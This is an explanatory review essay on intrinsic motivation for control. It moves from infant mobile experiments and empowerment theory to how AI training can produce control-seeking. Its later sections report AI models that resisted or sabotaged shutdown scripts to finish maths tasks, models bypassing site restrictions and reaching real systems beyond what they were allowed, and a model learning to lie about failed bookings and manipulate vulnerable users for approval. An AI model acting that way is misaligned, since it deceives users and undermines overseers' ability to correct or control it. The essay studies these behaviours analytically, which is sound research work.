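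Spisak and colleagues suggest that infants may need the same components. The babybot gives reason to doubt this, because it favours its connected limb without prediction, exploration or muscle commands. Removing a component from a model shows what that model depends on, but a baby may work differently.

They also stress that their model has no rewards. But its designers chose what training would push the network toward, and their critics Xu and Triesch consider this much the same as designing a reward. Either way, training pushes the network toward surprise, and it moves the mobile because doing so produces surprises.

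### Influence as the reward

Xu and Triesch (2025), in *From Kicking to Causality*, come closest to giving a simulated infant an intrinsic reward for control. The reward is the influence of an action:

influence = distance between what happens after the action and what happens overall

Suppose a baby kicks half the time, and the mobile moves 5 units after each kick and stays still otherwise. The outcome after a kick is always 5, while overall it is 5 half the time and 0 the other half. Turning one set of outcomes into the other means shifting half of them by 5, so the distance is 2.5. For an arm with no ribbon, the two sets are the same and the distance is 0. The distance would also be 0 for a baby that kicked nonstop, because every outcome would follow a kick. This agrees with what Sloan and colleagues say about pauses.

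The simulated infant had a detailed body with 12 movable joints and saw the mobile through a camera. When the mobile moved only in response to the infant, the infant learned to move the connected limb whether it was rewarded for the mobile's movement, for visual change or for influence. Xu and Triesch then shook the mobile continually with a strong random force. The rewards for movement and visual change were now high whatever the infant did, so it learned nothing from them, the same trouble that curious agents had with a noisy television. It still learned to move the connected limb when rewarded for influence.

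In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch (2026) use a simpler model to propose an experiment that could distinguish a liking for influence from a liking for movement. In this version, the mobile turns by itself and stops when the baby moves the connected limb.

One of their simulated infants resembles the babybot. When a limb moves, its probability of moving again goes up by 1 percent if the mobile moves too and down by 0.5 percent if it does not. Moving the connected limb always stops the mobile, so this infant learns to keep that limb still. The other limbs become more likely to move each time they move while the connected limb is at rest, which at the start is four times in five, so they move more and more. An infant drawn to influence moves the connected limb more, as it would with an ordinary mobile.

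Xu and Triesch leave the experiment with real babies to future research. It would be useful because a baby that wants to see movement and one that wants to affect the mobile should favour different limbs. Babies might also like to see a turning mobile stop, so the experimenters would need to check how babies react to stops they did not cause.

Another of their results probably does not count against empowerment, although it seems to. When moving the limb made the mobile jump at random to one side or the other, a rival model based on controllability failed to detect the connection. That model measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the mobile on average, which is close to the quantity that empowerment maximises. But the mobile stays near the centre while the limb is still and usually jumps well away when the limb moves, so its position is a good indication of whether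 the limb has moved. An exact calculation would therefore show that the limb has influence, so the failure seems to come from how they estimated or used the measure.

### When the ribbon comes off

The mechanisms differ more clearly in the behavior they predict after an experimenter disconnects the mobile. An extinction burst, a brief rise in the movement that used to move the mobile, is a natural test case.

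| Mechanism | What drives the movement | After disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reinforcement | Reward when the mobile moves | Decline |
| Coupled oscillators | Feedback between leg and mobile, no reward | Decline once the mobile is at rest |
| Information gain | Uncertainty about whether anyone responds | Outside the model |
| Surprise-seeking prediction | Surprise | Burst in some runs |
| Causal learning, influence only | Influence | Decline |
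| Causal learning, influence and surprise | Influence and surprise | Burst |

Butko and Movellan's model treats the presence of a partner as fixed, so it cannot represent a partner who stops responding halfway through. A version that allowed for this might well produce a burst, because the partner's sudden silence would create new uncertainty to resolve.

Spisak and colleagues found no burst on average with the on-off mobile, and an apparent one with the proportional mobile that was hard to see in single runs. Xu and Triesch produced a burst by adding a surprise term, which jumps when a movement no longer has its expected effect. They set the weight of this term to match the kicking that Rovee-Collier and colleagues recorded in 1978, so the model's close match to those infants was fitted rather than predicted.

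Without that term, the infant rewarded for influence moves less once it loses that influence. The effect-seeker would likewise press less if its lamp broke. A burst of activity, like the infants' anger, therefore suggests only that the baby expected an effect that failed to appear, not that it has an intrinsic reward for control.

Real infants do not show the burst reliably. Michael Lewis and colleagues saw one in their 1990 experiment with the string. Sloan and colleagues' infants stayed as active as in their best minute but did not clearly exceed it, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to get the mobile back. But Sloan and colleagues averaged activity over about 96 seconds, so they could easily have missed a short burst. A baby that doubled its activity for ten seconds would raise such an average by only a tenth.

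Results with infants' voices are just as mixed. Xu and Triesch describe an experiment by Venditti and colleagues in which 64 infants aged seven to eight months vocalised more when they got responses, and more still when the responses stopped. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (2026) reports no such increase when responses were interrupted. It suggests that the infants may have had too little time to learn that their sounds brought responses, though 20 minutes was enough in Venditti's experiment. Babies also call out more when an adult's face suddenly goes still, but by then they have had months of experience with adults who answer.

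The best evidence that expectation matters comes from *From movement to action*, in which Zaadnoordijk and colleagues recorded EEG from infants aged three to four and a half months. When their movements stopped having effects, some infants showed a brain response typical of an unexpected event. Those infants also had a more pronounced burst of movement in the limb that had produced the effects. Both responses are signs that an infant had learned the connection, so the correlation between them does not establish that surprise causes the burst. It does suggest why group averages are so unreliable, since only some infants in a group may have learned what to expect and so be capable of surprise.

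### Harder to find than it used to be

Even the basic finding that infants detect contingencies looks less robust now than it did in 1990. According to Spisak and colleagues, recent studies have found it harder to demonstrate than the early literature suggests. In a 2020 study, Jacquey and colleagues tested 104 infants aged four to eight months. Those who could move a cartoon face with one arm were not significantly more active overall than those who had no control over it, although their activity rose faster. Most of the early experiments took place in babies' homes, where fewer babies drop out.

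Spisak and colleagues still regard two findings as reliable at around six months. Infants move a connected limb more than an unconnected one, and they are more active than infants who receive the same stimulation without controlling it. Both effects are clearer when the response is either on or off, because a small extra movement can then turn it fully on, whereas the same movement changes a proportional response only slightly.

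In Tajikistan, many babies spend most of their first months in a *gahvora*, a cradle that binds their limbs. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* (2026) reports that three-month-olds raised this way learned to move a mobile, kicking more with the leg that moved it. After the mobile was disconnected, they kept kicking at a high rate and became frustrated.

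These babies are a useful case for the old dispute with Clark Hull. If infants value moving things with their legs only because it has brought rewards before, babies whose legs have been tied down should be slow to start doing it, and these babies evidently were not. But they had still been able to get results by crying and sucking, and they may just have liked watching the mobile turn.

### Do people look for empowerment?

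Older children and adults can choose among many actions, so researchers can test whether they prefer the ones that open up more options. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle and colleagues, 2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 people playing Little Alchemy 2. Players start with air, earth, fire and water and combine objects to make new ones, up to 720 in all. Some objects combine with many others, while some cannot be used to make anything new.

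Players favoured combinations that seemed likely to work, but also those likely to give them objects from which they could make many more. Their preference for such objects disappeared in a version of the game that used meaningless symbols instead of recognisable objects. Evidently, people used what they know about the world to guess which objects would lead to many others.

Brändle and colleagues describe the preference as an intrinsic motivation. But the goal of the game is to make new objects, so even a player who cares only about the final collection, with no special liking for options, would early on want an object that can produce many others. The disappearance of the preference does not distinguish between these explanations, because a player who enjoys having options also needs to know which objects provide them.

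A player's last move would be more informative. If players know the game is about to end, a fertile object is no longer useful to them, so only those who like options for their own sake should still give something up to get one. Even then, some players could choose it out of habit from earlier moves.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), by Yiu, Allen, Ginosar and Gopnik, examines how children and adults decide what to act on when learning what causes what. Yiu and colleagues separate two things that empowerment combines. Controllability is how reliably an action determines its result, and variability is how many different results the available actions can produce. An ordinary light switch has high controllability and low variability, a slot machine has the reverse, and a good piano is high in both.

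In one study, children and adults choosing how to intervene were sensitive to both how varied the results were and how well they could control them. This fits empowerment better than a taste for novelty, which would favour varied results whether or not anyone could control them. It also fits White's observation that children play longest with things that let them try further changes.

However, people can use controllability as a clue without enjoying control. Someone who wants to understand a machine or get a particular result from it should start with the knobs that have a definite effect.

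### One general drive or many specific ones

If people do have an intrinsic motive to seek control, it could be one general drive for influence or a collection of narrower ones. Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes disagree about which it is.

In his online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Cannell argued that a single drive for empowerment explains much of what looks complicated in human motivation, including curiosity, play, and the pursuit of knowledge, status and power. He allowed for exceptions, chiefly sexual attraction and love, because an organism that wanted only empowerment would not reproduce. Byrnes thinks that evolution gave people and other animals many specific innate drives, including separate ones for motor play and the pursuit of status.

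Two explanations have been offered for why newborn bats flap their wings while human infants do not flap their arms. One is that each species has its own innate drives. The other is that both have the same general drive, which leads each to practise the movements that work for its body. Flapping has a large effect for an animal with wings and very little for one with arms, so a general drive could lead bats to practise it and infants not to.

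The strength of that reply depends on when the flapping starts. A newborn bat cannot fly, so if the drive rewards influence the bat already has, flapping must have some effect it can feel right away, such as the push of air against its wings. If the drive rewards influence the bat will have in a few weeks, the newborn's brain must somehow predict flight. A specific drive to flap requires neither, because it can evolve without the animal knowing what its wings are for.

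The ribbon and mobile are a better example for Cannell. Our ancestors never controlled a hanging toy with a ribbon around the ankle, so babies cannot have an innate drive for exactly that. Their behavior must come from something more general, although a liking for things that move would be general enough. Selection can also favor a narrow reward, such as the bonus for half-open boxes that Singh and colleagues found, though their search did not include a general reward for influence.

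A drive for status is harder to distinguish from a drive for influence, because people with high status usually have more influence over others. Separating them requires cases where someone can have one without the other, such as an honour that carries no power or an important decision that nobody will ever credit to the person who made it. If a general drive for influence fully explained the desire for status, people should prefer making the uncredited decision whenever the honour would not lead to influence later. Many people also care about recognition, which favours a separate drive for status, though they may have learned to value recognition because it so often brought influence.

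## How training could produce control-seeking without planning, 2018–2026

Singh and colleagues' search could build a useful means into the reward because it compared many agents over whole lifetimes. Most AI systems get their reward from a designer who wants a task done and never mentions control. Such a system may still seek control without working out that control would help it. The reward or the training procedure sometimes favours control indirectly, and training can also leave a system pursuing a means that is no longer useful.

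### Opposite rewards that keep an agent alive

The curious agents that Burda and colleagues trained on Atari games tended to stay alive, although their only reward was for observations they failed to predict. The researchers had removed the usual reason to survive, which is that dying ends the run and all further reward. In ordinary training, an agent that gets a positive reward at every step does better by living longer, whatever the reward is for. A constant reward of 1 per step is enough for a high score in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. If every step brings a negative reward, the agent tries to die as quickly as possible.

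Burda and colleagues hid the end of each run from their agents, so dying didn't cut off their rewards but only returned them to the predictable start of the game. In Breakout, a half-demolished wall of bricks was harder to predict than a new one. When one curious network controlled both paddles in Pong, it learned to keep the ball in play so long that the software running the game broke.

These agents had a model of the game but used it only to calculate their reward. A model-free algorithm chose their actions, so they learned to value survival without planning for it. If each death had led to an unfamiliar level, the same reward should have trained them to die.

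Something like that happened in experiments by Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*. Their novelty-seeking humanoid robots, in simulation, jumped off a cliff, which gave them a greater variety of falls. SMiRL itself, short for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", gives agents the opposite reward:

reward = log2 of the probability that the agent's model gave to the new state

The agent fits this model to the states it has already visited in the current run. A state with a probability of 1/2 gets a reward of −1, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 gets −10, so the agent does best by staying in familiar states. Berseth and colleagues tested it in environments that become disorderly on their own. In Tetris, where blocks pile up unless the player clears them, the agent learned to play without dying. In a shooting game, it learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid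 sliding toward a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground.

In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and it could escape to a safe room through doors that moved between runs. It learned to search for the doors, even though searching increased its surprise at first. A model-free learner can acquire this plan-like behavior without planning, as value spreads backward from the room to the doors. The agent needed an extra reward for exploring before it learned to reach the room.

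Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in a static world a SMiRL agent may find a trivial solution, such as doing nothing. It should also be willing to give up control. If it could shut itself in a quiet cupboard with no handle on the inside, it would get nearly the best possible reward, while an agent that maximises empowerment would stay out. The SMiRL agents therefore learned to value control over disturbances without being rewarded for control itself.

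In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of acting for itself, pressure towards control-seeking can come from the algorithm. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that such agents often learned safe and successful behaviour even when the researchers set every reward to zero or reversed its sign. The algorithms assign low values to whatever the recordings do not cover, so the agents learn to stay in situations like the recorded ones. If the recordings mostly show a robot on its feet, the agent has an incentive to stay on its feet. The agent learns to prefer familiar situations, which may give it a lot of control or none.

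### A training loop that selects for influence

A system that predicts what people will click on can improve by predicting better or by making people more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when systems learn to do the second. They call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and they found that changing the training method can reveal it.

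One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the reward on the next move by 1. The designer wants an agent that considers only the current reward and leaves its future inputs alone, so the agent should defect, and plain learners almost always did.

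Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each still adjusted itself only to its current reward. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per move and one that always defects earns −0.5, so population-based training tends to copy the cooperators. It can do so even when it compares learners on a single move.

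Q-learning, a standard model-free method, failed in three of five runs even without an outer loop, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because the agent tended to repeat itself, its estimate for each action came mainly from moves that followed that same action. It was therefore often comparing 0 for cooperating with −0.5 for defecting, which offset the immediate advantage of defecting.

Each learner in the population consisted of one number, which set its probability of defecting, so it could not store a plan or a value for control. The learners only behaved as if they were investing in their future, because training kept copies of the ones that behaved this way. The Q-learner did store values, but its high estimate for cooperating came from an error in estimating the immediate reward.

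The same outer loop had a similar effect in a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing people an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article tended to leave. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused extra change only at accuracies above 60 percent. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the simulation so that recommendations would change the users. The result is evidence that a training method can increase such changes, but not that any real news service works this way.

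Another attempted fix was to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that any learner that invested in future reward left the benefit to another. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news service.

### Approval from people who can be influenced

Language models can learn to influence the people who rate them in much the same way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, on approval ratings from simulated users. They prepared about 128,000 opening situations in 28 settings. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. It could discover better-rated replies only through random variation in what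 it wrote.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one group of settings, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decided. The simulated users who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. This is control in the plain sense, because the model's reply affected what the user did, and that affected the model's reward. Williams and colleagues admit that this part of the setup is unrealistic.

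Researchers set up therapy-like conversations in which only 2 percent of users were responsive to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Training rewarded approval, so if the model valued influence over users at all, it had learned to. It targeted only 2 percent of users, which is some evidence that it did not value influence more generally, since a model that did might have tried to steer the other 98 percent too. This evidence is not conclusive, because those users may have been too hard to steer.

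The model learned to manipulate users without written reasoning, which the researchers had not used in training. When they let the trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it often wrote about manipulating users, nearly always supposedly for their benefit. Although this text reads like planning, the researchers call it motivated reasoning and warn that it may not reflect how a model really reaches its answer.

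The main objection is that other language models played the users. Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes tasks.

### Keys that no longer open anything

A learned tendency to seek influence should fade once it stops being rewarded, unless the agent comes to value influence for its own sake. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, call this process intrinsification. People are not born wanting money, for example, but having it so often precedes something enjoyable that the brain comes to respond to money itself. They suggest that an AI agent that repeatedly did better after gaining power might likewise come to want power in general. They call this the most speculative part of their survey and say that goals can drift in this way only if agents keep adapting after training.

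Clark Hull would have called the money a secondary reinforcer, and such reinforcers lose their value when no reward follows them. Association therefore gives power a learned value, but something else has to maintain that value when reward no longer follows.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes where it needed a key to open each chest. It was rewarded for opening chests but not for picking up keys. Since the training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, another key was always worth having. They then tested the agent, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though this delayed its rewards.

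*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a goal that would lead an agent to collect spare keys, because it rewards keys as well as chests. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent with this goal behaves much like one whose goal rewards only chests, but with 10 keys and 3 chests it makes long detours for keys. An agent that had learned to value keys, and whose value for them no longer changed, would make the same detours. To distinguish between these two explanations, an experimenter could let the agent keep learning from chest rewards alone and see whether it stops collecting spare keys.

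Collecting shields is closer to what people mean by keeping control. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting apples and penalised when monsters caught it. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. It trained in runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always around. In test runs of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in runs of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

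Shah and colleagues also trained an agent that never stopped learning. It got a reward for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back faster when more were left. It cut down nearly everything, earned almost nothing for a long time, and then learned to leave enough trees standing. Continued learning can therefore undo intrinsification as well as make it possible. When the researchers stopped trees from growing back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down and could not recover through further learning.

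Something similar may happen with language models, which have learned from text about games. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent was drawn toward keys that had no use in its task and suggests that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress.

A program that learns a reward from people's choices can learn to reward a means as well as the end it serves. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that common methods confuse what people want for itself with what they want for its consequences. Suppose people regularly walk down a hallway to reach a kitchen, where they get a reward of 1 and the run ends. A program that watches them might wrongly assign the hallway a reward of 0.05 per step. For an agent that discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, standing in the hallway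 forever would then be worth 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 5, while entering the kitchen would be worth only 1, so the agent would never go in.

This would be an intrinsic reward in the strict sense, and the agent would keep pursuing it however much it learned. The same could happen with control if people often chose spare resources or wider access because these were useful. The paper's example proves that a slight confusion can have very bad results, but not that existing learned rewards contain such a confusion about control.

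### Turner's argument

Alex Turner's case for intrinsic power-seeking has six premises:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and autonomously.
2. Doing so will reinforce behaviour that completes tasks reliably, and this behaviour will generalise.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The systems will complete these tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore repeatedly reinforce them for seeking power.
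6. There is a decent chance that the parts of the network this strengthens will put gaining power for the system first, and not only for its user.

He concludes that there is a decent chance such a system will seek power for itself when it can. The first two premises are easy to accept. The next three are plausible when the task is running a business, if power includes money and computing capacity, but less so when the task is summarising a document.

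Most of the disagreement will probably be about the sixth premise. When an agent rents a server while working on a job, it might do so to finish the job or because it tends to acquire servers, and feedback on the result reinforces both tendencies. Turner accepts this, which is why he favours feedback based on what happens inside the network. But if the evidence fits both tendencies, it gives no particular reason to expect the worrying one. The agents that hoarded keys and shields give the premise some support, because they learned something broader than their tasks required.

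Turner does not assume a grand plan. In his milder examples, an AI agent reserves a little more computing capacity than it needs and skims some of its user's money. In a more dangerous one, it copies itself to another set of computers in case something happens to the original, and explains that this will help it serve the user. The agent might do this even if it sincerely cares about people.

He compares the process to sycophancy, chatbots' habit of telling people what they want to hear. Raters approve of answers that echo their beliefs, so training reinforces echoing those beliefs as well as answering the question. The parallel is imperfect. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already in the text that models learned from. Flattery can also get a good rating in a single reply, whereas power usually takes longer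 to bring a reward.

Turner made two admittedly vague predictions about systems built within the following three years. Agents would be easier to steer toward seeking power than toward other goals. They would also seek power in situations unlike their training, but without seeming to follow a larger plan.

In the comments on LessWrong, an online forum, gwern objected that both already seemed true and that he would expect them of any flexible agent. Language models are easy to steer in general, and much of what they do follows useful rules of thumb that they can't justify case by case. On this view, Turner was describing ordinary instrumental behaviour carried out by habit.

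According to another commenter's paraphrase, Turner replied that this was the opposite of his point, which was that the agent as a whole would desire power without a broader plan that required it. He did not mean that small parts of the network desire power while the agent as a whole uses them for something else. Gwern said he did not understand the reply.

Part of the disagreement can be tested. Suppose a server failure would cost a user $100 and a spare server costs $3. If the chance of failure is 5 percent, the spare prevents $5 of losses on average, so it is worth renting. The user then moves to more reliable hardware, tells the agent that the chance is now 1 percent, and makes clear that saving money matters. The spare now prevents only $1 of losses on average. An agent that rents it only as a means of saving the user money should stop at once. An agent that rents it out of habit may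 continue until feedback about the waste changes the habit, and one with an intrinsic reward for capacity would still want the spare after that feedback.

If the agent's parameters no longer change, the last two may behave identically. The difference then matters mainly to a developer who hopes to fix the problem with more training.

### An empowerment term in a universal agent

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, by Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi, makes the stronger claim that power-seeking can come from an ideal learner's objective as well as from its pursuit of reward. The paper starts with Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that approximates a perfect planner by learning to predict its own actions. It then adds a penalty to the agent's objective, with weight λ, for the gap between the agent's current mixture of policies and the best policy. The original Self-AIXI has no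 such penalty (λ = 0).

Their next step is to equate two things that are usually separate. Hayashi and Takahashi put the agent's policies in place of the decoder that guesses actions from their results, although a policy chooses each action before the result is known. They obtain

variational empowerment = mutual information − gap between the current and best policies

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero, and they conclude that it maximises empowerment.

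The problem with this conclusion is that closing the gap raises the estimate to the level of the mutual information, as a better decoder did for Mohamed and Rezende, but does not lead the agent to states where it would have more influence. The substitution is also a problem because, over a single step, it makes the probability of an action given its result equal to its probability beforehand, so the mutual information is zero no matter what the agent can do.

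Hayashi and Takahashi also assume that the agent has unlimited computing power, can estimate empowerment, and includes the true environment among those it considers. They report no experiments. Their main illustration is an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward. It prefers the region where it has more control because it may find valuable strategies there. This is a reason to want control as a means, so the derivation doesn't show that an ideal learner would have an intrinsic reward for control without a designer adding one.

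### Where the pressure should be weak

Reinforcement can strengthen control-seeking only if control increases reward during training. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that agents with simple, easily achieved goals may gain little from more control. Charging agents for control also reduces what they gain from it. If training had billed an agent for every spare server and included plenty of reliable hardware, renting spares by habit would have lost money and the habit would have weakened.

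Short tasks give an agent less time to benefit from control. Williams and colleagues trained mainly on conversations of one or two turns, and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour when they tried conversations of up to ten. They attribute this result to unstable training, so it is weak evidence that length doesn't matter. A short horizon also doesn't protect against control-seeking if an outer loop selects among learners, as the cooperators in Krueger and colleagues' test show.

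Varied training can keep an agent from learning to pursue a means as if it were the end. In the game CoinRun, agents ran past the coin when it was no longer in its usual place. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced this error by placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels. The equivalent for control-seeking would be to include training tasks in which extra resources or access are useless.

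Developers can also penalise excess directly, but only if they notice it. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total, with little effect. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better. In the booking settings, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

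## What language models show, 2022–2026

Researchers can ask a language model about power directly, which they can't do with an agent that hoards keys in a maze. Many models now also work as agents that run commands and use websites, so researchers can compare their behaviour with their answers. Both kinds of evidence are hard to interpret, because a model that requests more computing capacity might be seeking it for its own sake, repeating what training rewarded, or acting on an inference that its task requires it.

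### Questions about power

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had a language model write large sets of questions for testing other models, including questions about whether they would like more power. Hadshar (2023) reports in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that larger models and those with more training on human ratings more often expressed a desire for power and for avoiding shutdown. These models were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so some of the answers may reflect guesses about what the questioner expected. A model also gives up nothing by saying yes to power in a questionnaire. As of Hadshar's review, there were no public examples of an AI system seeking power against its developers' intentions.

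*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One power-seeking test, adapted from Perez's questions, has 1,000 multiple-choice items about situations where the model has no obvious task. The score is how often the model picks the option that gives it power. Another test has 400 items in which the model plays an agent and plans a task over several turns of increasing pressure. It scores plans to accumulate resources or empower the model, with more weight on those that come early and spontaneously.

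Comparing the two scores could help separate intrinsic from instrumental control-seeking, but the main text reports only their average. Suppose one model scores 0.5 on the questions without a task and 0.1 on planning, while another scores 0.1 and 0.5. Both average 0.3, although only the first seems to prefer power when it has no task. The terminology is also confusing, because Huang and colleagues define power-seeking as an instrumental sub-goal that helps a system achieve its assigned objective, yet call the test without a task "Intrinsic Power Preference".

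Separate scores would still be ambiguous. Taking away the task removes one reason to seek power, but a model with the goal of helping people could choose an influential position as a means to that goal. In the planning test, a request for more resources may simply be part of a good plan. Both tests also ask models only to describe what they would do. A high score without a task would be only weak evidence for Alex Turner's prediction that models will seek power without a larger plan.

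Three of Alibaba's Qwen models can answer directly or reason in writing first. With reasoning, their scores on misaligned motives were 18 to 33 percent higher. These figures are averages across curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy. The clearest increase was in favouring AI, so the averages provide little evidence about power-seeking. Even a rise in power-seeking alone would be ambiguous, because reasoning could help a model infer that power is useful or give it more opportunity to act on an existing preference.

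One of Huang and colleagues' tests of self-preservation is more informative because it changes only one consideration. They chose dilemmas that a model consistently answered the same way, then added a threat to the model's survival if it gave that answer. If the model switches, the threat evidently made a difference. It still isn't clear whether the model values survival for its own sake or because it must survive to pursue other things it cares about.

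### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 the AI safety group Palisade Research reported that some models would sabotage a shutdown to finish a task. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the group's study, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested 13 models. The models solved maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

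The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 2 percent in o3 and 0 in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when they told it explicitly to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the current task, and to 2 percent when they told it that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, run mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had to collect maths problems one at a time and submit its answers at the end. When it asked for the third problem, it was told that its next request would shut it down, so it could not both obey and submit its answers. Each result below comes from 1,000 runs.

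| What Gemini was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but it will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to save answers or submit them early. Gemini's 7 percent compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 percent of runs. In runs with the warning, Gemini sometimes tried to disable or rename the shutdown script. Whenever it failed to comply in these runs, it mentioned finishing the task or not losing its progress in its written reasoning.

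Google DeepMind argues that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance. The clearer wording also eliminated it in o3 and o4-mini, in at least 500 runs each. Palisade's clarifications worked less well, even in DeepMind's version of the experiment, so the exact wording matters a great deal. The two teams' explanations still overlap. Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete the task, and they had not claimed that the models had a general wish to survive.

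Asking for shutdown after the answers are in withdraws the further benefit, because staying on can no longer help with the maths. A model that valued staying on for its own sake would still have a reason to resist. Gemini never resisted, so any such preference must be weaker than its tendency to follow a clear instruction, though one could still exist. In the lamp example, the effect-seeker would also refuse to press at a penalty of 1, and an experimenter who tried only that penalty would miss its intrinsic reward of 0.2. Google DeepMind accepts that models may have a mild preference for self-preservation and considers this experiment too noisy to measure it.

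Ambiguous instructions explain why a model might put the maths first, but staying on to finish the maths is still instrumental. One commenter on DeepMind's post argued similarly that clear instructions had outweighed the model's reason to resist shutdown without removing it. Another thought that protecting the current task was enough to explain the results, without a general tendency toward self-preservation produced by reinforcement learning. That general tendency could be a learned value that doesn't depend on a plan. The first commenter doubted that the two were different, since a model that reasons more will conclude that staying on helps with many tasks.

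Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he objects to drawing broad conclusions from one kind of task in which the models could do no significant harm. He also notes that once the instructions were clearer, most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of 13. Ambiguous instructions alone don't easily explain Grok 4's resistance, since it often resisted even when told that shutdown should interrupt its task. But a robust desire to survive is also a poor explanation, because its resistance fell from 67 to 2 percent when the wording changed again.

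### Working around restrictions

Similar questions arise when models use real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by its model Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
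- using URL-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Running commands on someone else's server is control in the ordinary sense, and getting past a paywall gives a model access it didn't have before. The goal of finishing the task could explain both, but it leaves open why the model treated a restriction as an obstacle instead of a reason to stop. The model may have reasoned that the task mattered more than the restriction. Or training may have rewarded it so often for getting past error messages and other barriers that it now does so without weighing the two, like the cleaning robot that wedges doors open after a lucky accident.

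Gaining more access than a task requires would be a better sign that a model seeks control for its own sake. A model might collect login tokens for sites it didn't need, or keep control of a server after getting its data, much as the maze agents collected spare keys. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) offers some evidence against such a drive in four more serious cases. Claude models in hacking exercises had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them online, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic found that the models never strayed from trying to solve the exercises and in some cases tried to stop. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as blaming poor operational security, motivated reasoning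 and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

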